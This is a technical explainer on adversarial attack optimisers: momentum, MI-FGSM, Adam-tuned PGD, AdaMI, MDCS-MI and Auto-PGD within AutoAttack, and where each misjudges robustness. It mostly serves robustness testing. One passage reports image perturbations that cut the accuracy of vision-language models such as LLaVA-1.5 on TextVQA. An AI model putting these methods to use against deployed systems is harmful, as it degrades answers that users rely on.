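Heavy-ball momentum, which Polyak introduced in 1964, keeps a running sum of gradients $g_t$ and moves the input along that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x L(x_t, y), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \alpha g_{t+1}).$$

The sum starts at zero, and the decay factor $\mu$ controls how quickly old gradients lose influence. Gradient components that keep changing sign partly cancel. If the gradient stays constant, the sum approaches $1/(1-\mu)$ times the gradient, so a decay factor of 0.9 eventually makes the steps ten times as long.

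A narrow ridge shows both effects. Suppose the loss depends on two pixel perturbations between −1 and 1:

$$L(x_1, x_2) = 0.1(x_1 + x_2) - 0.5(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The ridge runs along the diagonal where $x_1 = x_2$. It rises gently towards the best allowed point, (1, 1), and falls away steeply on both sides. The table shows two searches from (−0.2, 0.2) that use the raw gradient with $\alpha = 0.9$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ measures progress along the ridge, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ measures how far the search is to one side of it.

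| Iteration | Sum, no momentum | Difference, no momentum | Sum, $\mu = 0.5$ | Difference, $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.26 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.72 | −0.16 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.45 | 0.09 |

The search crosses the ridge at every iteration without momentum. Adding momentum makes it cross less often, keeps it closer to the ridge after the first iteration and moves it 60% further along the ridge.

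Attacks in the L-infinity norm usually take the sign of the accumulated gradient. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, set out the main versions. The best known is MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2018:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

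The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every iteration's gradient the same L1 norm before the decay factor applies. Otherwise, a few large gradients could dominate the running sum. Under cross-entropy, for example, gradients tend to grow as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label, so later gradients would outweigh earlier ones.

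When an attack uses sign steps, momentum changes an update only if it changes the sign of at least one component. On the same ridge, sign steps of 0.4 without momentum alternate forever between (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). The gradients at these two inputs are (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.5), so each step undoes the one before. With a decay factor of 0.9, the second update uses 0.9 times the first gradient plus the second, which is (0.15, 0.23). Both components are positive, so the search moves along the ridge, and it reaches (1, 1) on the fifth iteration.

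A decay factor of 0.5 gives (−0.05, 0.35) instead. Momentum almost removes the backward pull on the first pixel, but the sign function turns −0.05 into a full step back, and the search stays in the same cycle. A shorter step would also have worked here. Sign steps of 0.2 lead from (−0.2, 0.2) to (0, 0), which is on the ridge, and from there to (1, 1).

Momentum can also make the search less precise. In the one-dimensional example, normalised momentum with a decay factor of 0.9 carries the search past the peak for an extra step in each direction. It then swings between 0 and 0.75, wider than the original cycle between 0.25 and 0.5. Momentum therefore doesn't remove the need for shorter steps near a maximum. Auto-PGD combines a momentum term with a rule for halving the step size.

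If the decay factor exceeds 1, old gradients gain weight with every iteration. At 1.4, the first gradient of a ten-step run has about 21 times the weight of the last. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports that success on the attacked model, an Inception-v3 classifier, rose as the decay factor approached 1.0 and fell beyond it. This result fits the arithmetic, though the paper tested variants of momentum attacks rather than standard PGD.

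Nesterov's version computes the gradient at a point further along the accumulated direction, so the search can react before it overshoots:

$$x_t^{\text{ahead}} = x_t + \alpha g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t^{\text{ahead}}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t^{\text{ahead}}, y) \rVert_1}.$$

The input then moves by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$, as before. As written, the formula's look-ahead is tiny on a large image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and the absolute values of each normalised gradient sum to 1, so after ten steps the average magnitude of a component of $g_t$ is at most 0.00007. Dividing by the mean absolute gradient instead of the sum would make the look-ahead comparable to a real step. The choice makes no difference for MI-FGSM, because the sign function doesn't depend on overall scale.

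Tao and colleagues compared these updates in an attack on three ImageNet classifiers at once, using the classifiers' combined logits. They allowed a radius of 8/255 and ten steps, and measured success on the same three models:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps, no momentum | 91.9% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| Nesterov look-ahead | 97.3% | 95.4% | 91.8% |
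| MI-FGSM | 97.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% |

Momentum raised success by 5.6 to 13.0 percentage points, and looking ahead added nothing further. However, the attack without momentum used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, so a pixel value could not reach its limit if its gradient changed sign even once. Momentum makes sign changes rarer, so part of its advantage may come from moving pixel values further, which longer steps could also have done.

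### Adam and tuned PGD

Adam, an optimiser from neural network training, keeps two running averages for every pixel value, one of the gradient and one of its square. Written for an attack, with all operations applied to each pixel value separately, the update is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\nabla_x L(x_t, y),$$
$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)^2,$$
$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \delta}\right).$$

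The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Most implementations also correct the averages in early iterations because both start at zero. When $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\delta$ are all zero, the fraction is the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is the sign step of ordinary PGD.

With the usual settings, Adam preserves information that the sign function discards. It scales each step by the running average of the gradient divided by the square root of the running average of its squares. If a pixel value's gradient stays constant, this fraction is close to 1 and the value moves by about $\alpha$. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the squares still average 1 but the gradients nearly cancel, so with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the step settles at about $0.05\alpha$. Adam therefore shortens the step for pixel values that oscillate and keeps it long for the rest.

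Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size than other optimisers. Uesato and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on models with saturating activations such as the sigmoid. One possible reason is that Adam barely moves a pixel value when its gradient is much smaller than the constant $\delta$, whereas a sign step still moves it by the full step size.

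The researchers found sign steps of about $\varepsilon/10$ with cross-entropy suboptimal on every model they had tested over the previous year, across MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They recommend starting with the margin loss and Adam with a step size of 0.1, cut tenfold after half the iterations and again after three quarters, but stress that testers must tune these values for each model. A step size of 0.1 is a third of the radius on MNIST but 3.2 times the radius on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, any full-length step in the first half of the run therefore takes a pixel value to one of its limits.

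To see what tuning could achieve, they searched a grid of PGD variants, including this Adam schedule, and kept the one with the highest success rate. The table compares the results with published figures for three models from 2017 to 2019. TRADES is an adversarial training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019.

| Model | Published attack | Robust accuracy | Tuned attack | Robust accuracy |
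|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.03% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% | 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1,000 steps | 56.53% | 50 steps, 20 restarts | 54.05% |

At the same budget, tuning lowered accuracy by 0.59 percentage points on the MNIST model and 0.03 points on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and by 2.48 points on the TRADES model. Both attacks on the TRADES model used 1,000 gradient steps per image, but the tuned attack divided them among 20 starting points. The grid varied the optimiser, schedule and loss together, so the comparison can't show how much of any gain came from Adam or from the decaying step.

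Gowal and colleagues suggest choosing the optimiser, loss and step size with a single restart, then using the remaining computation for more restarts. They also report that a schedule can help against gradient masking without many steps.

### Convergence proofs for adaptive sign attacks

The classical guarantee applies to steps along the gradient, and sign steps can break it even when the loss is concave. Suppose the ridge in the earlier example is a sharp crease:

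$$L(x_1, x_2) = 0.1(x_1+x_2) - 0.4\,|x_1-x_2|.$$

On either side of the crease, the gradient is (0.5, −0.3) or (−0.3, 0.5), so a sign step always raises one pixel value and lowers the other by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. With decaying steps from (−0.2, 0.2), the search converges to (0, 0), while the maximum is at (1, 1). It can escape only by landing exactly on the crease. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, can have creases like this.

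Tao and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the step size hidden in the sign function. The sign of a gradient is the gradient divided by its absolute value, so a sign step of length $\alpha$ is an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha/|\partial L/\partial x_i|$ for pixel value $i$. This hidden step size grows as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, whereas convergence theory requires it to shrink. In the one-dimensional example with $\alpha = 0.25$, it is about 0.4 at the starting point and 2.5 at the point 0.25, close to the peak.

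The 2025 and 2026 papers each replace the sign function with a different scaling. The 2025 attack, AdaMI, divides the MI-FGSM momentum by a running average of its own past size:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0$ and a negligible $\delta$, AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM. Adam's running average uses squared gradients, whereas AdaMI's uses the squared momentum.

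The 2026 attack, MDCS-MI, multiplies the momentum of each pixel value by a factor that can only fall:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|},\, d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi(x_t + \alpha_t d_t g_{t+1}).$$

The factor starts at 1, and a pixel value never moves by more than $\alpha_t$ in one step. It moves by less whenever its momentum is below its earlier peak. If successive gradients nearly cancel, the momentum is small and so is the step, whereas the sign function would still produce a full step.

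Both papers prove convergence under similar assumptions. The loss must be concave on the allowed set, the gradients and the set must be bounded, the step must shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the decay factor must fall geometrically, as $\mu\lambda^{t-1}$ with $\lambda$ below 1. Let $\bar{x}_T$ be the average of the inputs visited in $T$ iterations. The theorem for MDCS-MI states that

$$L(x^*) - L(\bar{x}_T) \le O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

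The AdaMI bound depends on the momentum accumulated for each pixel value. It shrinks at the same rate in the worst case and can be tighter when the accumulated momentum is small for many pixel values.

Concavity is the weakest assumption. Both papers defend it by noting that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image and that the allowed set is small. But a higher loss at one point does not show that the loss is concave, since a convex loss can also rise towards the edges of the set. Gowal and colleagues point out that cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex in the input when the classifier is linear, and they found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models behave almost linearly around test images. For such models, the loss may be closer to convex than to concave.

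The theorems also concern the average input, while the algorithms return the last one. This is easy to fix by returning the input with the highest loss, because the proofs bound the average loss over the run and the highest loss is at least as large. The short runs are a bigger limitation, because one term in the bound is proportional to $1/((1-\lambda)^2 T)$, which equals 100,000 for the $\lambda$ of 0.999 and the ten iterations used in both papers' main experiments. The 2026 experiments also kept $\alpha_t$ constant, so only the factors $d_{t,i}$ could shorten the steps.

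MI-FGSM already succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of images when the attacked models were ImageNet classifiers without adversarial training, so neither new attack could add much. In the attack on three classifiers at once, AdaMI's success rates on the attacked models were 98.2%, 96.6% and 96.2%, which are 0.7, 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's.

The differences were larger on LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, two models that answer questions about images. The attacks perturbed only the image. The table gives the models' accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. In half of the tests, the prompt also included text that a separate program had extracted from the image.

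| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 22.8% | 21.5% |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 24.5% |

AdaMI lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 percentage points more than MI-FGSM. The two papers report identical figures for PGD and MI-FGSM, so their results are probably comparable. Adaptive scaling may not explain the whole gain, because the new attacks can also take longer steps. In the 2026 paper's classification tests, the MDCS-MI step was between two and four times $\varepsilon/T$, while MI-FGSM conventionally uses $\varepsilon/T$. AdaMI's running average starts at zero, which makes its first step longer than $\alpha$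 (about $3.2\alpha$ if $\beta$ is 0.9). Running MI-FGSM with equally long steps would show how much the scaling itself contributes.

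## How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a very large step size and halves it when the loss is not rising often enough. Croce and Hein designed it so that the tester chooses only the iteration budget $N$, and every other constant stays the same across models, datasets and radii. A run first explores the whole allowed set and later searches around the best input it has found. It switches according to how the loss behaves during the run, whereas the piecewise and cosine schedules set every step size in advance.

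### The update and the first step

In the L-infinity norm, each iteration begins with an ordinary sign step of length $\eta_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

It then combines this step with the previous movement:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

The first iteration has no previous movement, so it goes all the way to $z_1$. For the L2 norm, the update uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of the gradient's sign, and the constants stay the same.

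Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. Plain sign steps of this length would move every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits at each iteration, so the search would jump between corners of the allowed set.

The momentum term changes this. The table shows the perturbation of one pixel value, in units of $\varepsilon$, when the attack starts from the original image and the gradient changes sign at every iteration.

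| Iteration | Sign of gradient | Plain step of $2\varepsilon$ | With Auto-PGD's momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | − | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | + | 1 | 0.375 |
| 4 | − | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | + | 1 | 0.406 |
| 6 | − | −1 | −0.422 |

The swings settle at about 0.43 on either side of zero, less than half the size of the plain swing. A pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign stays at its limit. If the gradient then changes sign and stays that way, the value moves from 1 to −0.5 and reaches −1 one iteration later. So the search can hold some pixel values at their limits while it tests intermediate values for others.

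Auto-PGD's momentum averages movements, each based on the sign of the current gradient alone, whereas MI-FGSM accumulates gradients and takes the sign of the sum. The averaging doesn't lengthen the steps. Away from the limits, a pixel value moves by $\eta_t$ per iteration if its gradient keeps the same sign, and by $0.6\eta_t$ if the sign alternates.

Croce and Hein's released code starts each run from a random point. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched off the random start for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and the success rate of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. In the L-infinity norm, a likely reason is the long first step, which makes the next input depend on the starting point only through the signs of the gradient there.

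### Where the checkpoints fall

Auto-PGD reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints. Croce and Hein place checkpoint $j$ at iteration $w_j = \lceil p_j N \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up and the fractions follow

$$p_0 = 0, \qquad p_1 = 0.22, \qquad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}.$$

The first interval takes 22% of the budget. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. The second checkpoint is therefore at 22% + 19% = 41% of the budget and the third at 41% + 16% = 57%. After the checkpoint at 87%, the next interval would be 4%, so the minimum of 6% applies, and the last two checkpoints are at 93% and 99%.

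Auto-PGD has eight checkpoints in a 100-iteration run. At each one, it keeps its current step size only if the loss rose in at least 75% of the iterations since the previous checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Iterations in interval | Rises needed to keep the step | Step after the checkpoint if every one halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | $\varepsilon$ |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | $\varepsilon/2$ |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | $\varepsilon/4$ |
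| 70 | 13 | 10 | $\varepsilon/8$ |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | $\varepsilon/16$ |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | $\varepsilon/32$ |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | $\varepsilon/64$ |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | $\varepsilon/128$ |

The smallest possible step is $\varepsilon/128$, and the released code can use it only for the hundredth update. The paper's pseudocode never uses it, because the check at iteration 99 comes after the final update.

The long first interval gives the search time to try distant parts of the allowed set. Later checkpoints come closer together because short steps tend to improve the loss more often but by less. The checkpoints also scale with the budget. A run of 1,000 iterations keeps the step of $2\varepsilon$ for at least 220 iterations, whereas a run of 100 may leave it after 22. The budget therefore affects the search from the start, which addresses Croce and Hein's criticism that ordinary PGD does not adapt to its budget.

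### Two reasons to halve the step

Auto-PGD records the highest loss so far and the input that produced it. At each checkpoint, it applies two tests, called here the rise test and the record test, and halves the step size if the search fails either.

The rise test counts the iterations that increased the loss. The search fails if

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1} \mathbf{1}\big[L(x_{i+1}, y) > L(x_i, y)\big] \;<\; 0.75\,(w_j - w_{j-1}),$$

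where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the loss rose and 0 otherwise. A search that alternates between two inputs on either side of a peak raises the loss half the time, so it fails. The size of the increases plays no part. Twenty-two rises of 0.001 pass the first checkpoint, while 16 large rises and six tiny drops do not.

The record test detects searches in which the loss often rises but the record does not improve. Suppose the loss climbs through 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, drops back to 1.0 and repeats. Four comparisons in five are rises, enough to pass the rise test, but the record stays at 1.4. A search fails the record test if the record has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step was not halved at that checkpoint. The second requirement gives a newly halved step one full interval to produce a better input.

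After halving the step size, the search returns to the input with the highest loss so far and continues with the shorter step. The released code also stores the gradient at that input, so returning to it needs no extra computation. Each image in a batch has its own step size and highest loss, so the search can be exploring for one image while refining for another.

Returning to the record input doesn't reset the momentum. The next update adds a quarter of the previous movement, which includes the jump back to that input. If the jump is long compared with the new step, the search can overshoot the record input instead of refining it.

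### A complete run at a radius of 8/255

The following invented run uses 100 iterations and cross-entropy loss. Step sizes are on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the first is 16, twice the radius of 8. The highest loss so far starts at 0.20.

| Checkpoint | Step since last checkpoint | Rises | Needed | Record loss, before and after | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16 | 12 of 22 | 17 | 0.20, 0.90 | 8 |
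| 41 | 8 | 15 of 19 | 15 | 0.90, 1.10 | 8 |
| 57 | 8 | 13 of 16 | 12 | 1.10, 1.10 | 4 |
| 70 | 4 | 11 of 13 | 10 | 1.10, 1.22 | 4 |
| 80 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 8 | 1.22, 1.25 | 2 |
| 87 | 2 | 6 of 7 | 6 | 1.25, 1.25 | 2 |
| 93 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 5 | 1.25, 1.27 | 2 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 5 | 1.27, 1.27 | 1 |

At iteration 22, the record has improved a lot, but the loss has risen only 12 times, so the search fails the rise test. It halves the step to 8 and returns to the input with loss 0.90. At iteration 41, it passes both tests, with exactly the 15 rises required.

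At iteration 57 the search has more than enough rises but no new record. Because the step was not halved at the previous checkpoint, the search fails the record test. It returns to the input with loss 1.10, continues with a step of 4, and sets a new record by iteration 70. At iteration 80 the record has improved again, but six rises are too few, so the step falls to 2.

The record is unchanged at iteration 87, as it was at iteration 57, but this time the step stays the same because Auto-PGD halved it at the previous checkpoint. The seven losses in this interval might be 1.14, 1.17, 1.20, 1.23, 1.18, 1.21 and 1.24. If the loss at iteration 80 was 1.12, the first of these counts as a rise, even though the search had just returned to an input with loss 1.25. The code compares each loss with that of the previous update and ignores the return, so the first loss after a halving is more likely to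 count as a rise.

The search passes both tests at iteration 93. By iteration 99 the loss has risen only three more times, so the search returns to the input with loss 1.27 and makes its final update with a step of 1, an eighth of the radius.

The paper's pseudocode returns only the input with the highest loss. If the classifier made its only error at iteration 95, at a loss of 1.24 that was below the highest, the pseudocode would not return the misclassified input. The released code stores misclassified inputs separately and counts the image as broken, although it doesn't stop the run at the first error.

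### Ten iterations, and rounding in the code

For a budget of 10, the paper's formula puts checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The intervals last three iterations, then two, then one each. In intervals this short, the 75% threshold requires the loss to rise at every iteration, so any drop halves the step size. In a run of 100, the loss can drop five times in the first interval and the step size can still stay the same.

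With a checkpoint interval of one iteration, a drop in the loss could mean that the search is oscillating, or only that it overshot once on the way to a better region. A rise is equally weak evidence that the step size is good, because a badly chosen step size can still raise the loss once.

The released code differs slightly from the formula because it rounds the interval lengths down instead of rounding the checkpoints. The first interval has $\lfloor 0.22N \rfloor$ iterations, and each later one is $\lfloor 0.03N \rfloor$ iterations shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of $\lfloor 0.06N \rfloor$. Any of these three numbers that would be 0 is set to 1. Torchattacks uses the same rounding. The table gives the smallest step available for the final update with the code's checkpoints.

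| Budget | Checkpoints in the formula | Checkpoints in the code | Smallest step, formula | Smallest step, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, then every iteration to 10 | $\varepsilon/32$ | $\varepsilon/128$ |
| 20 | 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19, 20 | 4, 7, 9, then every iteration to 20 | $\varepsilon/64$ | $\varepsilon/4096$ |
| 50 | 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47, 50 | 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 | $\varepsilon/64$ | $\varepsilon/16$ |
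| 100 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 | the same | $\varepsilon/128$ | $\varepsilon/128$ |

The two versions agree at 100 iterations, but at other budgets the code can check much more or much less often. With 20 iterations and a radius of 8/255, the last step can be as small as 0.002 on the 0–255 scale, which is too small to achieve anything. With 50 iterations, the code checks only five times, so the step cannot fall below 0.5 on the same scale.

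Three smaller differences affect the tests themselves:

- The code halves the step if the share of rises is 75% or less, while the formula requires it to be below 75%. In a run of 100 this matters only at iteration 57, where the code needs 13 rises instead of 12.
- The code skips the record test at the first checkpoint.
- The code does not store the starting loss in the list it uses to count rises. The first comparison is therefore with zero, the placeholder in an unfilled entry of that list.

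The result of the comparison with zero depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy is positive, so the first iteration counts as a rise even if the loss fell. The DLR loss is never positive on a correctly classified image, so the first iteration counts as a failure unless it causes a misclassification. With 100 iterations, this affects only one of the 22 comparisons in the first interval. With ten iterations, the first interval has only two comparisons, and both must be rises to avoid halving the step size. Under the DLR loss, the first check therefore always halves the step size unless the first update causes a misclassification. Under cross-entropy, the check depends only on whether the second update raised the loss.

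Torchattacks runs Auto-PGD for ten iterations by default, with one starting point and one gradient per update, while the released code defaults to 100 iterations. Two testers who both report "Auto-PGD with default settings" may therefore have run very different attacks. A Torchattacks user who wants the schedule that Croce and Hein tested has to set the number of steps to 100.

### Auto-PGD inside AutoAttack

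Croce and Hein built two versions of Auto-PGD into AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that has become a standard robustness test. The standard version of AutoAttack consists of:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, one run for each of nine wrong labels.
3. A targeted version of FAB, also with nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and uses only the model's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

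The three gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run. Each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image that neither version of Auto-PGD breaks has gone through 1,000 Auto-PGD iterations. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The targeted loss directs the search towards a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$L_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})},$$

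where $z_{\pi_k}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Croce and Hein compared the nine targeted runs with five random restarts of the untargeted DLR version. The targeted runs left lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although they also had up to 900 iterations per image against 500. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on most models.

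In their 2025 ablation, Melis and colleagues measured what each part of the ensemble contributed on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. They recorded the success rate after each attack in the sequence, using random starts and no gradient averaging.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | + targeted Auto-PGD | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
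| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 40.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Sparse ResNet-18, masked gradients | 65.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% |

On the adversarially trained models, Auto-PGD found almost every adversarial example that the whole ensemble found. The other two attacks took most of the running time. On the WideResNet, the two versions of Auto-PGD took 556 seconds, while the full sequence took 2,452. But on the model with masked gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate by 9.6 percentage points, so a tester who dropped it would have overestimated that model's robustness.

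On a randomised classifier, the gradient at the same input may point in a different direction at each evaluation. For these models, AutoAttack averages 20 gradient computations at each input, a technique called expectation over transformation. It runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with the untargeted DLR loss. Croce and Hein classified the resulting images five times and averaged the accuracy, so that a single chance error would not decide the result. Cross-entropy left lower accuracy than DLR in all nine of their tests of randomised defences. They suggest that lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label helps when an error has to recur across evaluations.

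### Where the loss is a poor guide to progress

Averaging makes the direction of each update less noisy, but it does not steady the tests that set the step size. Both the released code and Torchattacks average the gradients from repeated passes but take the loss from the last pass alone, so every comparison in the rise test is between two noisy losses, each from a single pass.

If the noise is much larger than the real changes in the loss, about half the comparisons are rises by chance. An interval of 22 iterations then has about 11 rises, and reaches the required 17 less than once in a thousand runs. Even an interval of six reaches the required five only 2.4% of the time. In more than nine runs in ten, the adaptive rule would halve the step at every checkpoint, whether or not the search was making progress, and so become a fixed schedule that ends at $\varepsilon/128$.

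Noise can also produce an unusually high loss that remains the record for the rest of the run. Each halving of the step size then returns the search to that input, even if other inputs have a higher average loss. Averaging the 20 losses as well would reduce the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 4.5, and it would need no extra passes because the program already computes all 20.

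Recent results on randomised models show that AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose internal units start in random states. The randomised version of AutoAttack, which uses Auto-PGD with 20 gradients per update, left 76.63% robust accuracy. Ordinary PGD with 100 iterations, five restarts and five gradients per update left 76.10%, a difference within the variation between trained copies of the model. Adversarial examples made on a different network, a ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, about six percentage points below the AutoAttack result, without using the model's own gradients. Noisy step-size decisions in Auto-PGD may have contributed to the overestimate, but so may unhelpful gradients, and the experiments do not separate the two.

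*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models that mask their gradients, making them unhelpful to attacks, even though every component is differentiable. Black-box attacks were partially effective against single models, but combining several models into a randomised ensemble defeated those attacks. The paper estimates that such ensembles score close to the best published AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

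Even without randomness, zero gradients stop Auto-PGD from moving the image. An unchanged loss doesn't count as a rise, so Auto-PGD keeps halving the step, although no step size would help. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with the same step-size rule and two losses on a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence, a ResNet-110. They measured 89.48% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has included automatic checks for models it may evaluate incorrectly, and its code looks for zero gradients at the starting point when it uses a DLR loss.

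Changing the loss does not help when the classifier itself is discontinuous, because the gradient gives little information about the classifier's output beyond a jump. Against a 2020 defence of this kind, the two versions of Auto-PGD left robust accuracy at 39.99% and 32.34%, while Square Attack left it at 20.44%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

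On some models with masked gradients, Croce and Hein found that a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked better than any shorter step they tried. They describe PGD with such a large step as an informed random search. Auto-PGD also starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, but a random search seldom raises the loss in three quarters of its iterations, so the rise test tends to shorten the step on models where a long one works best.

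When Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy, the input it keeps as its record is not always the one closest to an error. Suppose a three-label classifier assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at one input, and 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 at another, with the correct label first. The cross-entropy losses are 0.92 and 0.73, so Auto-PGD keeps the first input as its record and returns to it after halving its step size. But the second input is closer to an error, which would take a shift of just over half a percentage point of probability from the correct label to its closest rival, compared with more than five points at the first input. With the margin loss, Auto-PGD would keep the second input instead.

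## Does Auto-PGD find more adversarial examples than a fixed step?

In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, Auto-PGD usually found adversarial examples for more images than the best fixed-step PGD they tried. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the advantage was mostly a few tenths of a percentage point. But on some models with suspected gradient masking, plain PGD with very large steps succeeded on more images than Auto-PGD. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues reported that fixed-step PGD is often the stronger attack, but two of their Auto-PGD figures conflict sharply with other runs.

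### Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD

The 2020 comparison covers 43 models trained for robustness in the L-infinity norm: 31 on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100, nine on MNIST and one on ImageNet. Every attack had five runs of 100 iterations per image. The six versions of PGD used steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. The momentum term is the same as Auto-PGD's, so PGD with momentum and a step of $2\varepsilon$ differs from Auto-PGD only in that it never halves the step and never returns to its best input.

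For each model, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with whichever of the six versions left the lowest robust accuracy. The averages in the table are over all 43 models.

| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD came out ahead | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and $\varepsilon/4$ | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin (CW) | 37 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
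| DLR | 35 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

This is a demanding test for Auto-PGD, because a tester can identify the best of the six versions only by running all of them, which takes six times the computation. However, the test includes only three step sizes, and another value between $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ might have done better on some models.

Many of the differences on individual models are small. Under cross-entropy, the count of 32 includes two ties, so Auto-PGD was strictly better on 30 models. Its lead was 0.25 percentage points or less on half of those 30 and more than one point on only three, with a maximum of 1.91 points.

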